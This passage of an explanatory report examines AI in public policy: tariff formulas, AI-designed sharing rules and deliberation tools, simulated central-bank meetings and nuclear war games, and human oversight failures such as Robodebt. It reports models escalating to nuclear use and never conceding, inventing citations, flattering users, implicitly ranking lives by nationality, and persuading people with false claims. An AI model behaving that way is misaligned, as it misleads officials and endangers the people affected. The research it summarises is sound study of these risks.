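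The White House disputed outsiders' account of its method without denying that anyone had used AI. The chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers said that "someone else in the administration" had suggested the formula, and the Treasury secretary denied being involved. Public evidence neither proves nor rules out that an official asked a chatbot.

If an official did ask a chatbot for a tariff plan, the question already contained much of the value judgement. The prompts people tried assumed that trade deficits were a problem for tariffs to solve. Grok did at least warn that such a plan could defeat its own purpose, according to Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI*.

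### What became of the tariffs

Trump suspended most of the higher rates within a week, and his government later negotiated new ones with many countries. Even so, Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found that the tariffs in force in December 2025 were still strongly correlated with each country's 2024 trade deficit, which the formula had used to set the original rates.

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs by six votes to three (Popli, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*). It held that the emergency law Trump had relied on did not let a president impose tariffs. Because the ruling was about who had the power to set them, the Court would have struck them down even if the formula behind them had been flawless. Customs officers stopped collecting the tariffs four days after the ruling, and a temporary 10% charge under another law replaced them (Anadolu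 Agency, 2026, *Why Trump’s temporary global tariffs are expiring and what comes next*).

When that charge expired on 24 July, the government imposed duties of 10% to 12.5% on 60 economies, citing their failure to keep out goods made with forced labour. Mondaq's *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy* (2026) considers the new duties' legal basis much firmer. The rates are fairly close to the 10% to 13% that AEI's correction would have produced, but they come from a different argument.

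By early August, the government had refunded about $100 billion to importers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump administration refunds roughly US$100 billion in tariffs* (2026). By 26 October, it had validated nearly $138 billion of an estimated $166 billion in refunds, though it had not necessarily paid all of that. The National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds* describes an appeal over who can benefit from a general refund order.

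### Democratic AI

The tariff formula took its objective from the president and his officials, whereas researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to draw one from the people affected. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster et al., 2022) used an economic game in which players start with unequal amounts of money and decide how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grows, and a rule then divides it among the players. They earn real money, so they have a reason to care which rule applies.

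In a hypothetical round with two players, a rich player has 10 coins and puts 5 into the fund, while a poor player has 2 coins and puts in both. The fund of 7 coins grows by 60% to 11.2.

| Sharing rule | Rich player gets | Poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| In proportion to the coins each put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins each put in | 3.7 | 7.5 |

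People could defend any of these as fair. Koster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to design a rule that most players would vote for, rather than choosing between these themselves. They then let people play under the AI's rule and a rival and vote for one. The AI's rule won the majority vote and was more popular than several standard rules and rules that human players had designed. It reduced the players' initial inequality and penalised those who benefited from the fund without contributing, so it most resembled the last row of the table.

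This is an advance on planners such as the AI Economist, whose builders write a definition of welfare into the reward function. Nobody specified how much weight the system should give equality. It found a compromise between equality and reward for effort that people preferred to alternatives, including ones that other people had devised, when their own money depended on the choice.

The researchers still chose the objective, which was to win a majority with one vote per player. A system trained the same way on the three groups would pick policy A because two of them do best under it, even though the third would get almost nothing. If the system had to win everyone's consent, or avoid leaving any player much worse off, it might learn a different rule. Elections have the same weakness, but most democracies use courts and constitutional rights to limit what a majority can do. The game had no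 equivalent limits.

The game also posed a much easier problem than governments face. Everyone affected was playing, everyone's gains were in the same currency, and the players could see how each rule had treated them before they voted. A pension reform affects people who aren't yet born, changes health and free time as well as income, and may take decades to show its results. Koster and colleagues suggest only that the method "may be useful" for designing policies that most people prefer. That claim would be most believable for a repeated local decision, such as how neighbours share the costs and savings of a common heating system.

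### The Habermas Machine

Votes on a sharing rule show which rule players prefer but not why, and the players have no chance to persuade one another. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system for groups that discuss an issue, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people can reach legitimate agreement by giving one another reasons.

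It works in several steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on an issue.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might support.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predictions to select the best ones.
4. The members rank the selected statements and write criticisms of the winner.
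5. The system revises the statement in the light of the criticisms, and the members vote again.

Tessler and colleagues trained the system to maximise the group's approval. They tested it on British participants, who discussed subjects such as Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage and universal childcare. The experiments involved 5,734 people in all. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. The successful statements followed the majority's position but included the dissenters' concerns. The researchers repeated the findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

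These results are strong evidence that a model can help people see what they agree on. This could be useful to a minister who hears mostly from organised campaigns, because the draft also includes the opinions of people who don't campaign.

People can often agree on a statement because it leaves out what they would dispute. Pensioners, taxpayers and tenants might all approve of "Nobody should be unable to heat their home", which doesn't specify who pays. Designing a system to win approval encourages statements like this one, since a precise figure gives somebody a reason to object. A better test for policy would require participants to agree on a fixed budget, where every extra pound for one group has to come from another.

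The Schulze method doesn't escape Arrow's theorem either. It always produces a consistent ranking, so it has to break a different condition, which is that the order of two statements shouldn't depend on how people rank a third. This matters little when a group can reject the result and try again, but it would matter more if the winning statement became law.

Later work has mostly raised questions about how to use such tools. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that people have speculated plenty about language models in public deliberation but done relatively little research on whether they work. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics and argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation. If people reach agreement by approving a machine's draft, they may learn less about one another than they would by arguing in person.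 The drop in division is some evidence against this worry, but it doesn't show whether people came to understand their opponents or merely liked the wording.

### Deciding who takes part

Both projects give the public more influence over the weights than the tariff formula did, but somebody still has to make part of the political choice about who counts, and by how much, before the first vote. Koster and colleagues gave each player one vote, and Tessler and colleagues recruited people in Britain. These decisions were sensible for an experiment, but they leave out people whom a real policy would affect. People who hope to immigrate have no say in a British group's statement on immigration, and future generations and people in the countries most at risk have no say in its discussion of climate change.

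A model could simulate a Bangladeshi farmer or a child born in 2060 and include their supposed opinions in the draft. The designers would then have to decide how many such people to add and how much weight to give them, and a large enough number of future children could outvote everyone alive. Leaving the model to make these choices would only replace the designers' judgement with whatever values the model had picked up in training.

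Someone with the right to choose must therefore set the weights, but a model can inform that choice. For a fuel scheme, it could show parliament which option ranks first when members add up people's gains, multiply them or protect the worst-off, and how many people each option leaves behind. If the same option ranks first under all three methods, members can adopt it without settling their philosophical differences. If not, they can at least see which groups they are voting to put first.

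## What models choose when given policy decisions

If a minister asks a model to pick a fuel scheme without saying how to weigh the competing goals, the model will still pick one. Researchers have tested what models choose in such cases by asking them about laws, interest rates and nuclear weapons. Nearly all the models tested now have successors, so the exact figures matter less than what made the answers change.

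### Writing the reasons for a law

In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models the same 15 proposals from the Romanian parliament. They told the models to act as a Romanian legislative expert and write the official statement of reasons for each law. Each model wrote five statements per proposal, 450 in total. Another AI system then scored, out of 5, how close these were to the real statements.

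GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored about 4.6, and three of Meta's Llama models scored between 3.8 and 4.0. These scores probably overstate how well the models did. The AI judge never gave less than 3. It also tended to score longer answers higher, and the top three models wrote roughly twice as much as the others.

The models did best on laws that implement European Union directives, because the reasons for such laws follow a familiar pattern. They did worst on proposals with a local political background, such as one that set aside money for a particular religious institution, where they wrote plausible but generic reasons. Claude Haiku usually found the right sort of argument but sometimes invented article numbers or dates to support it, and a busy member of parliament could easily miss these errors.

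The six models date from 2025 or earlier, and Haiku and GPT-5-mini were small even then, so a current model would probably make fewer factual mistakes. But it still couldn't detect a private deal between parties from public documents. Lucau and Voicu also gave the models a finished law and asked them to justify it, so even a better model could score well by writing a good defence of a bad law.

### Setting interest rates

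The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the main American interest rate, suits an experiment because it meets about eight times a year and its main decision is a single number. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) had language models play the committee's members in a five-stage meeting. A later simulation, *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), predicted the committee's decisions in 2023 and 2024 with 93.75% accuracy, which would be 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings.

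Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, simulated 218 meetings, from 2000 to June 2026. Each simulated meeting works like this:

1. A program collects the economic data, regional reports and news that were available before the real meeting.
2. GPT-4o plays each of the twelve voting members, using a profile built from that person's career, past positions and recent speeches.
3. The members discuss the economy, then state the rate they favour.
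4. The chair proposes a rate and the members vote. If the proposal fails, the middle of the members' preferred rates becomes the decision.

On average, the simulated rate was 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) away from the real one. The committee usually leaves the rate alone, so even predicting "no change" every time would have been off by only about 12.6 basis points on average. The simulation had a larger advantage at the 74 meetings where the rate moved. Its average error there was 12.8 basis points, compared with 37 for "no change", and it got the direction right 92% of the time.

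GPT-4o's memory of the meetings does not seem to explain much of the simulation's accuracy. The model could state the decision for 97% of the meetings when Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it directly, without any economic data. But the simulation was nearly as accurate for the 22 meetings after the model's training data ended as for the 196 before, and nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings that the model could recall. The members' speeches may explain more of the accuracy, since officials often hint at how they will vote. The discussion explains none of it, because the results were slightly more accurate when the researchers skipped it and combined the members' opening views.

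The simulation therefore predicts a committee fairly well, but that doesn't make it a substitute for one. Kazinnik and Sinclair also gave it an invented scenario in which unemployment rose while inflation stayed high. With the members serving in mid-2026, the simulated committee cut the interest rate by 66 basis points over four meetings. When the researchers replaced four of the twelve members with past officials who had worried most about inflation, the committee raised the rate by 43 basis points. With four who had worried more about jobs, it cut the rate by 124.

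All three versions used the same economic facts and the same underlying model. The profiles determined how much weight each consideration received, so whoever wrote them largely determined whether borrowers would pay more or less. A government that let such a system set interest rates would first have to choose whom the system should imitate, a decision much like choosing whom to appoint to the committee.

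GPT-4o is more than two years behind the newest models, and a newer one might play the members more accurately.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Research on foreign policy has produced the most alarming results. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in war games. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and a few arms races ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the scenario.

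In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer crises with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved simultaneously, and occasionally an accident made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

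At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

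GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached that level twice when an accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when it had a deadline. In games without one, it was cautious, rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Crises and budgets often have deadlines, but officials who had tested the model only without one might have considered it safe.

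Payne had no human players to compare the models with, so he compares them with history, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. He considers two explanations for the difference. One is that leaders may hold back partly because they are afraid, as Kennedy and Khrushchev were during the Cuban Missile Crisis, while a model feels no horror at the thought of nuclear war. This would support the view that a decision-maker needs feelings. The other is that the historical record is short and the world has been lucky.

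A simpler explanation may be that the game's rules gave models good reason to escalate if they were playing to win. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding therefore usually lost territory, and winning never depended on how many people survived.

### Disposition, training text or instructions?

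Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that a war game between models shows how models behave but very little about how people would. They suspect that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use their weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would learn the threats but few of the doubts.

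This could affect advice on any policy. The Romanian statements of reasons are public documents too, and politicians write them to defend a law. A model that learns about government from official publications will learn much more about the official case for a policy than about ministers' worries.

Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory think AI players may escalate because of their instructions. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely, instead of choosing from a menu, and they avoided war. They avoided it again when League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear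 weapons.

The experiment was small, with only a few runs of each version. League and Dawson also acknowledge that their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and the free choice of moves, and that they don't know which difference mattered. They propose testing both with a few hundred runs of a single model. Still, their AI players presumably felt no more fear in the two peaceful versions than in the violent one, so a lack of fear can't fully explain the nuclear strikes.

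If they are right, the person who writes the objective bears much of the responsibility for what the model does. An instruction to win a border dispute leaves out what the country would be unwilling to do to win. "Cut the welfare bill by 5%" likewise omits the requirement that people not go hungry as a result.

### The same question, asked five times

In 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, which tests models' diplomatic preferences. Its researchers have since worked with Scale AI on a larger test of nuclear policy, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, changed which country the model was advising, and asked every question five times with the options in random order, producing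 about 380,000 answers. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four from Chinese developers.

When asked how far to escalate, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. No model chose nuclear use more than 2% of the time, and Claude never chose it.

These models look much more restrained than Payne's, partly because this study counts single answers and Payne's counts whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 32 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 48% of games would include at least one. Payne found 95%, about twice as many, so his rules, his deadlines or the back-and-forth between players must have raised the rate a great deal. Even so, a small risk in each decision can become a large one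 for a system that makes many decisions.

The models were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

The models' choices also depended on which country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of their answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since countries do have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes referred to those policies. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

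A fixed list of options can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14 cases, the models proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met, but the original questions had offered only cooperation or refusal.

Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts, so their results can't show whether the models were more or less aggressive than experts would have been.

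### What a life is worth

Policies on foreign aid, vaccines and refugees involve comparing the lives of people in different countries. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, tried to measure how models make such comparisons. The researchers repeatedly gave a model two outcomes and asked which it preferred. They then assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model picked the outcome with the higher utility more reliably when the gap between the two was larger.

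For lives, each outcome was a number of people in a particular country. The researchers fitted a curve to each country:

utility of *N* lives = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra life add less utility than the one before, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the model's choices. Comparing the curves for two countries gives an exchange rate between lives in each. Suppose, with invented figures, that *a* is 1 for both countries, while *b* is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. One life in the first country then has a utility of 2. Reaching the same utility in the second country takes about 2.7 lives, because ln(2.7) is about 1, so the choices would imply that one life in the first country is worth nearly three in the second.

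For GPT-4o, the method put the value of lives in the United States significantly below that of lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Nobody had given the model this ranking. If a government had used GPT-4o to divide up medical supplies, the ranking might have influenced who got them without appearing in any document that parliament could read.

Khan and colleagues replied in 2025 that preferences like these shift with the wording and format of the question. The instability that Jensen and colleagues found supports this objection. The experiment with "None of the above" also supports it, because a model forced to choose between two groups of people cannot answer that everyone's life counts equally. Jensen and colleagues also cite a test based on United Nations Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries. That result is hard to reconcile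 with a settled belief that American lives are worth less, although the two studies tested different things.

The objection weakens the claim that GPT-4o has a fixed scale of values, but it should not reassure a government that wants to use the model. Weights that change with the phrasing of a question are arguably worse than bad weights that stay the same, because officials can find and correct stable ones. Repeating the experiment on a newer model would give much stronger evidence of fixed values if the differences between countries remained after researchers reversed the order of the options, reworded the questions and allowed the answer that both outcomes are equally good.

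### When the minister has a favourite

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user or offer praise when an honest answer would be less welcome. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can encourage sycophancy because people tend to like being told they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

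A minister may reasonably ask a model for the best arguments for a price cap. But if she says she favours the cap and then asks which scheme is best, the model may lean towards her choice, and she may mistake her own opinion, better argued, for independent support. The arguments could look good even if they were poorly informed, since the models in the Romanian experiment wrote convincing reasons even when they knew little about the politics behind a law.

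Kazinnik and Sinclair ran a related test on their simulated committee, in which a president demanded an interest rate one percentage point lower. When only the chair gave in, the other members outvoted him and the rate barely changed. When every member knew about the demand, the rate fell by about a tenth of a percentage point, although nobody had received any new economic information. It rose by a similar amount when the president demanded an increase. This shows that a powerful person's wishes alone can affect a model's answer. It isn't clear evidence of sycophancy, because GPT-4o was playing human officials, who might also give way a little.

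A ministry can easily check for this by having three officials ask the model the same question. One says the minister prefers the universal payment, another says she prefers the targeted one, and the third doesn't mention her. If the recommendation changes to match the preference each official reports, it is useless as advice on which scheme to adopt. The easiest precaution is for the minister to keep her preference to herself until she has read the answer.

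### What counts as a good choice

In the Romanian and interest-rate experiments, a model scores well if it agrees with officials. Agreement is easy to measure, but this rewards a model for repeating officials' mistakes. In January 2022, American inflation was at its highest in about forty years, and the committee left its rate near zero. The simulated committee's rate was about 0.3 percentage points higher, which Kazinnik and Sinclair's method counts as one of the simulation's larger errors. But the simulated rate may have been the better policy, since the real committee started raising rates in March and many economists have since criticised it for waiting too long.

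Agreement with the public is a separate standard. Lucau and Voicu cite a study by Rozado, who gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 models and found that most gave left-of-centre answers. Such a model would agree with some voters much more than with others. The experiment with Democratic AI came closer to testing public agreement, because players voted on the system's rule for sharing money. In the experiments on laws, interest rates and nuclear crises, researchers did not ask the public what it would have chosen.

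The third standard is whether the choice leads to good outcomes, which is what people who want AI to decide policy promise. These experiments test this standard the least of the three. The AI Economist measured outcomes only in a simulated economy, and winning in Payne's games meant gaining territory in an imaginary war.

Interest rates would be a good starting point for a shadow record of a system's choices, because decisions are frequent and inflation and unemployment figures follow within a year or two. After ten years, economists would have about eighty decisions to debate.

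## Does human approval keep the decision in human hands?

Until a system has a record that long, governments will mostly promise that a person must approve its recommendations, as officials in the UAE and Ukraine already do. That promise means little unless the person could realistically refuse.

### What real approval requires

Suppose an energy minister is asked to approve a recommended fuel scheme. To judge it, she needs information, including the rejected schemes, the evidence behind the figures and the households that would lose. She needs time, which she doesn't have if 200 pages arrive at eleven the night before a 9 a.m. announcement. She or her staff also need the competence to tell a doubtful estimate of how many people will claim from a sound one, because the two look much alike.

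She must also have the power to refuse, which in practice requires an alternative. If nobody in the department can cost another scheme without the system, refusing means households get nothing in January. Finally, she must not be penalised for refusing. The UAE assesses ministers partly on how fast they adopt agentic AI, so a minister there who keeps rejecting a system's advice might worry about her rating. Elsewhere, newspapers may blame her for a wrong decision if she overruled the computer, but not if she followed it.

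Even a reviewer who has all this can make the results worse. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 3 of those, which leaves 7. She also wrongly overturns 5% of the 90 sound ones, which adds 4.5 errors on average. The total is 11.5 errors, compared with 10 without her review.

Fairly small changes reverse the result:

| Case | Errors without review | Errors with review |
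|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | 11.5 |
| She corrects 5 of the 10 wrong ones | 10 | 9.5 |
| She wrongly overturns only 2% of the sound ones | 10 | 8.8 |
| The system gets 20 wrong, and she still corrects 30% of them | 20 | 18 |

A reviewer who corrects 30% of the bad recommendations and overturns 5% of the good ones helps only if more than about 14% of the system's recommendations are bad. Improving the system can therefore lead her to introduce more errors than she corrects, even if she keeps working at the same rates.

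Some errors also do more harm than others. If the three she corrects would have cut off people's heating, while the ones she adds only replace the best scheme with the second best, her review is worth having. It reduces the total harm when each error she corrects would do more than one and a half times as much harm as each error she adds. Like the earlier example of a minister who reverses ten decisions, this assumes that each choice has a right answer.

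A ministry could test how often a reviewer catches faulty recommendations and how often they reject sound ones by mixing a few deliberately faulty recommendations with others that experts have already checked. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. Without such a test, nobody knows whether the reviewer is removing errors or adding them.

### What experiments have found

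Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice from a system, as when a minister adopts a fuel scheme because of a mistaken forecast. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a minister never thinks of lodgers because the model's output didn't include them.

In *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow algorithms more than human experts in a setting close to government. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. A second experiment, with 904 participants,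 gave the same result.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background and revealed a different bias. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. A reviewer with this bias tends to approve a system's discriminatory advice and question its other advice.

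The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, when officials had good reason to be wary of both algorithms and discrimination, so the result may not hold at other times. The main finding is also narrower than it seems, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a human adviser. A person who defers too readily to both would show no difference between them.

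Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from a wider body of research. He collected 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress human discretion, and seven demand that human input be "meaningful". Those seven suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. But Green finds that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people can't reliably oversee algorithms in any of these ways.

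People can trust an algorithm's advice too much or too little. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Explanations can increase people's trust in advice that is wrong, and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, persists after training. An algorithm can also change what people pay attention to. In simulated cases, judges and law students who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk than to other considerations. A minister who always sees a scheme's cost in large type may likewise start to care more about cost.

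Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and Green accepts that they overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Most of his evidence concerns decisions about individuals, and it predates the wide use of large language models.

Green also describes a contradiction that ministers could easily repeat by promising that an AI adviser will improve policy without influencing it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, then upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that never changes a sentence is pointless, and if it does change one, the judge is no longer deciding alone.

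*International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias has persisted with new AI tools, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for the result. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that language models explain their advice fluently, which makes it more believable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people who had fluent help felt they understood a subject well but learned the least. A minister in that position would sincerely tell parliament that she had understood the scheme, even if she had not.

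*Trusting the Tool* also reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. An official can check a quotation from the housing survey in a minute, but no explanation makes it easy to check a forecast of what three million households will do. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds mixed evidence on how time pressure affects reliance. It also notes that less confident people tend to seek more advice, so a minister three weeks into the job would probably rely on the model more than her predecessor did. But people rely less on a system when they have to justify themselves to others, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* considers important for elected decision-makers.

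None of these experiments tested a cabinet minister choosing a national policy with a language model's advice, so the size of the bias in that setting is unknown.

### An adviser that out-argues people

In these experiments, people mostly received a score or a suggestion. A language model can also argue and answer the minister's replies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a person.

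AI changed people's minds more than any of the human groups did. It beat ordinary people recruited online by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Many of them later practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

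The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants were largely unable to tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate.

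In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by 6.6 pence. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

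These participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, with little at stake, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. A minister has advisers she knows, rival departments that want her to hear the other side, and usually more than 14 minutes. The AI's advantage was also smaller with people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. But 5.4 points is still a clear advantage, and ministers make decisions on many subjects they know little about.

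An adviser told to inform may be less persuasive than one told to win. But it may still produce long, fast, fact-filled replies because users like them, and those features seem to have made the AI persuasive. Limiting it to one page per scheme would therefore be a simple precaution. Another would be a delay between the minister's conversation with the model and her decision, although Hackenburg and colleagues didn't measure how much of the effect remains after a week.

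### Robodebt

The software behind Australia's Robodebt scheme, which is often called a failure of automation, did little more than compare two sets of records and divide. For years the government had checked the incomes that benefit recipients reported against tax records. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated roughly 20,000 of the most serious. In 2015 the Department of Human Services devised a way to pursue many more, and the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, put it forward as a budget measure, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The government expected to recover A$1.5 billion. By late 2016 the new system could issue 20,000 debt notices a week.

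The system used income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. In an invented example, a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stops work and claims benefits for 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income for those fortnights, so she owes nothing. Averaging, however, assigns her an income of A$500 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$150, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes A$2,275.

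An expert report for the Royal Commission, described on Austaxpolicy, found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies Australian governments had developed since the 1980s. Averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The software matched records, averaged incomes and generated letters. People chose to treat an average as proof of a debt, cut back the manual checks and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, which sometimes required payslips they no longer had. Before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that it didn't comply with the law. When the commissioner later asked, one of them agreed that the department would leave unfavourable advice in draft.

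Ministers approved Robodebt, but the cabinet lacked accurate information about whether it was legal, which real approval requires. Two inquiries' accounts support this, though they differ on Morrison's responsibility. The Royal Commission criticised him for misleading the cabinet. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared him, concluding that he had relied on misleading departmental advice, and found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

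Many people objected to the scheme. In 2017 the ombudsman recommended reassessing the debts, a Senate inquiry called for the scheme to be put on hold, and Colleen Taylor, an employee, raised concerns inside the department. Tribunals also rejected income averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government did not concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, when it was facing a case in the Federal Court.

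By then the robodebt scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The mothers of young people who had died by suicide after receiving notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission. In its report, the Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

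More compassion among ministers might have helped. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) describes different mindsets towards social welfare, one of which recognises that many citizens will need income support at some time in their lives. Ministers who thought this way would probably have asked sooner why so many people were disputing their debts. But Taylor evidently cared, and she still couldn't stop the notices. The tribunals could rule on only one debt at a time, so each ruling spared one person while the department kept averaging everyone else's income.

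More power to object would have helped staff and tribunals most, provided it let them suspend the method itself. Ministers had that power throughout, but they needed either more concern or better information to use it. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* lists among the commission's recommendations a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making. Such a body could at least have noticed that tribunals kept ruling against the same method.

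### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraudulently claiming childcare benefit. It made them repay the benefit in full, in many cases tens of thousands of euros.

Software had a part in this from 2013, when the administration began using a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores, but did not see why they had scored highly. The model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. But the model did not decide who had committed fraud or how much they should repay, and the wrongful accusations had begun eight years before it was introduced.

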